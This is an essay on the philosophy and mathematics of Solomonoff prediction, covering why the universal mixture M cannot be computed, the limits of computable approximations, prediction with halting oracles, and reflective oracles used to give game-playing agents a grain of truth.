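Sterkenburg has a simple proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. If one could, another program could write 1s until the approximation showed that M's probability for another 1 was above one half, write a single 0, and start again. The wait would always end, because M's probability for the correct next bit converges to one on every computable sequence, including any that continues with 1s forever. But the program's output would also be a computable sequence, and M would give each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below one half, which contradicts that convergence.

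Leike and Hutter require an ideal to be at least limit-computable, because they regard it as useless if an ordinary computer can't approximate it. Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability is enough. Anyone who needs a forecast today has to stop refining the estimate at some point. If a program can decide when to stop, the forecasts come from a computable forecaster, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program can decide, people have no usable way to approximate M. This objection seems right about forecasting, because we can't tell how wrong today's guess is if we don't know when the guesses will settle.

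### What approximations keep and lose

The usual approximation gives every program a time limit. A mixture of forecasters that meet a computable limit is itself computable, and the proof of the regret bound still applies. On any data, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of each forecaster in it by at most a constant, but there is no such guarantee against slower forecasters.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this loss undermines another defence of M. When critics object that M depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, defenders answer that any two versions of M almost surely converge as data accumulate. When critics object that nobody can calculate M, defenders answer that people can use computable approximations. But computable approximations need not converge with one another, so defenders who rely on them can't use the first answer. Each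 approximation gives probability zero to its own Putnam sequence, to which another approximation may give positive probability. Neth cites a theorem that in such cases one of the two must give positive probability to the same evidence driving them towards maximal disagreement.

For example, suppose one person uses the fair-coin forecaster and another gives half the starting weight to the coin and half to "always 0". After twenty 0s, the first person still gives a 50% chance that the next symbol will be 0, while the second gives a probability within a millionth of 1. The first person's probability that every later symbol will be 0 stays at 0, while the second's approaches 1 as the 0s continue.

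People could avoid this by agreeing on a time limit and mixing the same set of forecasters, even with different weights. Neth objects that they would then be ruling out some computable sequences in advance, which M was supposed to make unnecessary. That is true, but the loss in accuracy seems small if the limit is as generous as Legg's 2^n steps and the data come from a computable world with ordinary resources. The loss could be much larger in a noncomputable world. When predicting a halting oracle's answers to a fixed list of questions, M loses only about 20 bits per million answers, and every computable forecaster eventually does far worse.

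Neth also considers someone who claims to hold M's probabilities and to use approximations only to report them. Neth replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only computable probabilities, so it is unclear what it would mean to hold M's. This reply assumes something close to computable physics, since an agent with a halting oracle could act on M's exact values.

### M as a standard of comparison

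Solomonoff suggested that his method could serve as a "gold standard" for systems that people can build. Sterkenburg finds little guidance in this, because any computable method counts as an approximation of M under some choice of universal programming language and time limit. The advice to approximate M then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg adds that if nobody has to run the ideal, a plain mixture of all computable forecasters would serve equally well, and its probabilities, unlike M's, would always sum to one.

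M is more useful for finding out what programs can't do. Its failure on the digits of Ω, for example, showed that no short program predicts them much better than chance, and nobody had to run M to know this. But an engineer can't use M to choose between two practical programs.

### Running M on the aliens' box

The owner of a halting oracle could calculate M's predictions. To check whether M's probability for a string is greater than t, the owner would write a program that adds up M's value from below and stops once the total passes t, then ask the oracle whether the program halts. Suppose the record has 1,000 symbols and the owner wants normalised M's prediction for the next one. M's value for each continuation is at least about 2^−1010. The owner would need about ten questions to place it between two neighbouring powers of 2, and ten more to narrow it to one part in a thousand. The two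 continuations would therefore take about 40 questions, or less than two days at one question an hour.

Conversely, a device that calculated M to any desired accuracy would be a halting oracle. To find out whether a 50-bit program halts, its user could write a program of perhaps 60 bits that runs it and then prints 0. The user would then run all programs in parallel, adding up their contributions to M's value for the string 0, until the total came within 2^−61 of the device's figure. If the 60-bit program had still printed nothing, it never would, because its contribution of 2^−60 would push the total too high.

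This makes the artificial intelligence that blocked the sale in Dai's story look odd. If it calculated M's probabilities, it had to contain a device as powerful as the one it rejected. If it used a computable approximation, it was not guaranteed to predict the box's answers as well as M would.

A world with one such box might have many. Dai imagined a hyperintelligent being that always produced the symbol with the lower probability under M, but in this world any customer could do so. Two customers might also play a guessing game, each using M to predict the other's next move. Their moves would depend on M's predictions, which no program can calculate, so neither player's strategy would necessarily be in the other's mixture. Each would still predict at least about as well as any computable forecaster, measured by log loss, but might not learn the other's strategy.

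### The same argument with stronger devices

Since the customers have halting oracles, they might prefer the version of M whose programs can consult one. This version predicts the digits of Ω, but the customers can't run it, even with their oracles. If they could, they could also generate a sequence by always writing the symbol to which it gave the lower probability. A program with a halting oracle could then produce that sequence, so the stronger mixture would have to learn to predict it, which contradicts how the sequence was built.

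Kusum states the general rule. For any oracle that gives definite answers, the best mixture for programs with that oracle makes predictions that those programs can't calculate. Calculating them takes a device that solves the halting problem for programs with the oracle, and the best mixture for programs with *that* device is again out of their reach. Sterkenburg makes the same point about every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which classifies problems by how many such steps they need. (Dai's regress of starting weights climbs the same ladder.)

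In 2009 Dai wondered whether a person could move beyond computable starting probabilities. A Bayesian isn't supposed to change their starting probabilities, but they could build and consult a hypercomputer, a machine that can compute things no program can. Dai suggested that one might treat the person and the machine as a single reasoner with noncomputable starting probabilities, but did not develop the idea further.

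A person can come to rely on a device's answers without changing their starting probabilities if their mixture already includes forecasters that read and use those answers. These forecasters gain weight as the answers prove useful. The person with the device can then beat an M that doesn't see the answers, for example on the star that blinks out Ω. But they can run only many of the forecasters in the oracle-equipped M, not the whole mixture, just as an ordinary person can run many of the forecasters in M but not M itself.

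### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

The argument works only if a program with the same powers as the predictor can compare the predictor's probabilities exactly with one half. Reflective oracles prevent this comparison. A query to a reflective oracle specifies a program, the data so far and a fraction p, and asks whether the program's probability of outputting a 1 is greater than p. That program may query the same oracle, even about itself.

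*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a program that queries the oracle on whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. A definite "yes" makes it output 0, and a definite "no" makes it output 1, so both answers are wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The rules allow any answer when the true probability equals the threshold in the query, so there is no contradiction.

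A program can find another program's probability to within a thousandth by asking the oracle about ten different fractions. The oracle's answers also divide up any probability that a program leaves unassigned by running forever, so the probabilities add up to one. A program with the oracle can therefore run a predictor that dominates every forecaster available to such programs, and the predictor is itself one of those forecasters. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also builds such a predictor, whose extra loss compared with a rival is limited by the rival's starting weight, as it is for M.

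A loss bound like the one in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) limits how often an adversary with the same oracle can make the predictor favour the wrong symbol. Suppose the adversary's program has a weight of 2^−30 in the mixture, and it uses the oracle to find which symbol the predictor considers less likely, then outputs that symbol. Whenever the predictor gives the wrong symbol the higher probability, it loses at least one bit relative to a forecaster that knows the adversary's program. Dominance limits the expected total of this extra loss to 30 bits, so this happens in at most 30 rounds on average. In all the other rounds the predictor gives each symbol a probability of exactly one half, and guessing by coin toss is right half the time. Dai's being, by contrast, makes M's best guess wrong in every round.

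### Building a reflective oracle

The first proof that reflective oracles exist, from 2015, gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found one that is limit-computable. At stage k, their algorithm assigns answers to the first k questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and discards the assignment if the results contradict it. Otherwise, it tries to extend the assignment to the next stage. If every extension is discarded, it backtracks. Because a reflective oracle exists, some infinite sequence of extensions is never discarded, and the algorithm's answers eventually settle.

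Such an oracle can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program could use the oracle to predict its answer to a question about the program itself, without asking that question. The program could then do the opposite with certainty, so any answer would be wrong. The random answers remove just enough information to prevent this. If the reflective predictor uses a limit-computable oracle, its total loss on the digits of Ω must therefore grow without limit.

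Leike and colleagues designed the construction for players who try to learn one another's strategies. Each player needs a "grain of truth", which means giving the other players' actual strategies a positive probability. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this works for a small set of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round, or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. A player who expects only these strategies has a best response in the set, but this is no longer guaranteed if tit for tat is added. With a reflective oracle, the set can include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set. Leike notes that an agent's environment can then contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, which the two customers with M lacked.

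*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) says that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem, and supplies one. It also extends the oracles beyond two symbols while keeping everything limit-computable. Its main result is that if players who don't know the rules of a computable game use Thompson sampling, each player's strategy becomes nearly a best response to the others', with probability approaching one.

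Kusum adds a guarantee that holds on every sequence, even one that no program or oracle could have produced. If rounds keep occurring in which the reflective predictor gives a 1 a probability between 60% and 70%, the share of 1s in those rounds ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it. (The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the edges.) If the share stayed well below 60%, a rival that copied the predictor but slightly lowered its forecasts in that range would outperform it by a margin that grew without limit. Dominance rules this out because the rival is in the mixture. The same proof doesn't work for M, whose mixture need not include rivals built from M's own predictions.

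In a computable world nobody could run the reflective predictor either, because reflective oracles are not computable. Sterkenburg's objection to limit-computable methods also applies to it. In a world with the aliens' box, the owner could calculate a limit-computable reflective oracle's answers to any accuracy, and so run the predictor. The owner could also use those answers to write a sequence on which the predictor never gives the next symbol a probability appreciably above one half. The predictor would lose about a bit or more on every symbol, while the owner, who can calculate the sequence in advance, would lose nothing. No program limited to the reflective oracle can beat the predictor by more than a constant, but the box's owner can, so the predictor can match every rival in its world only if nobody there owns a halting oracle.
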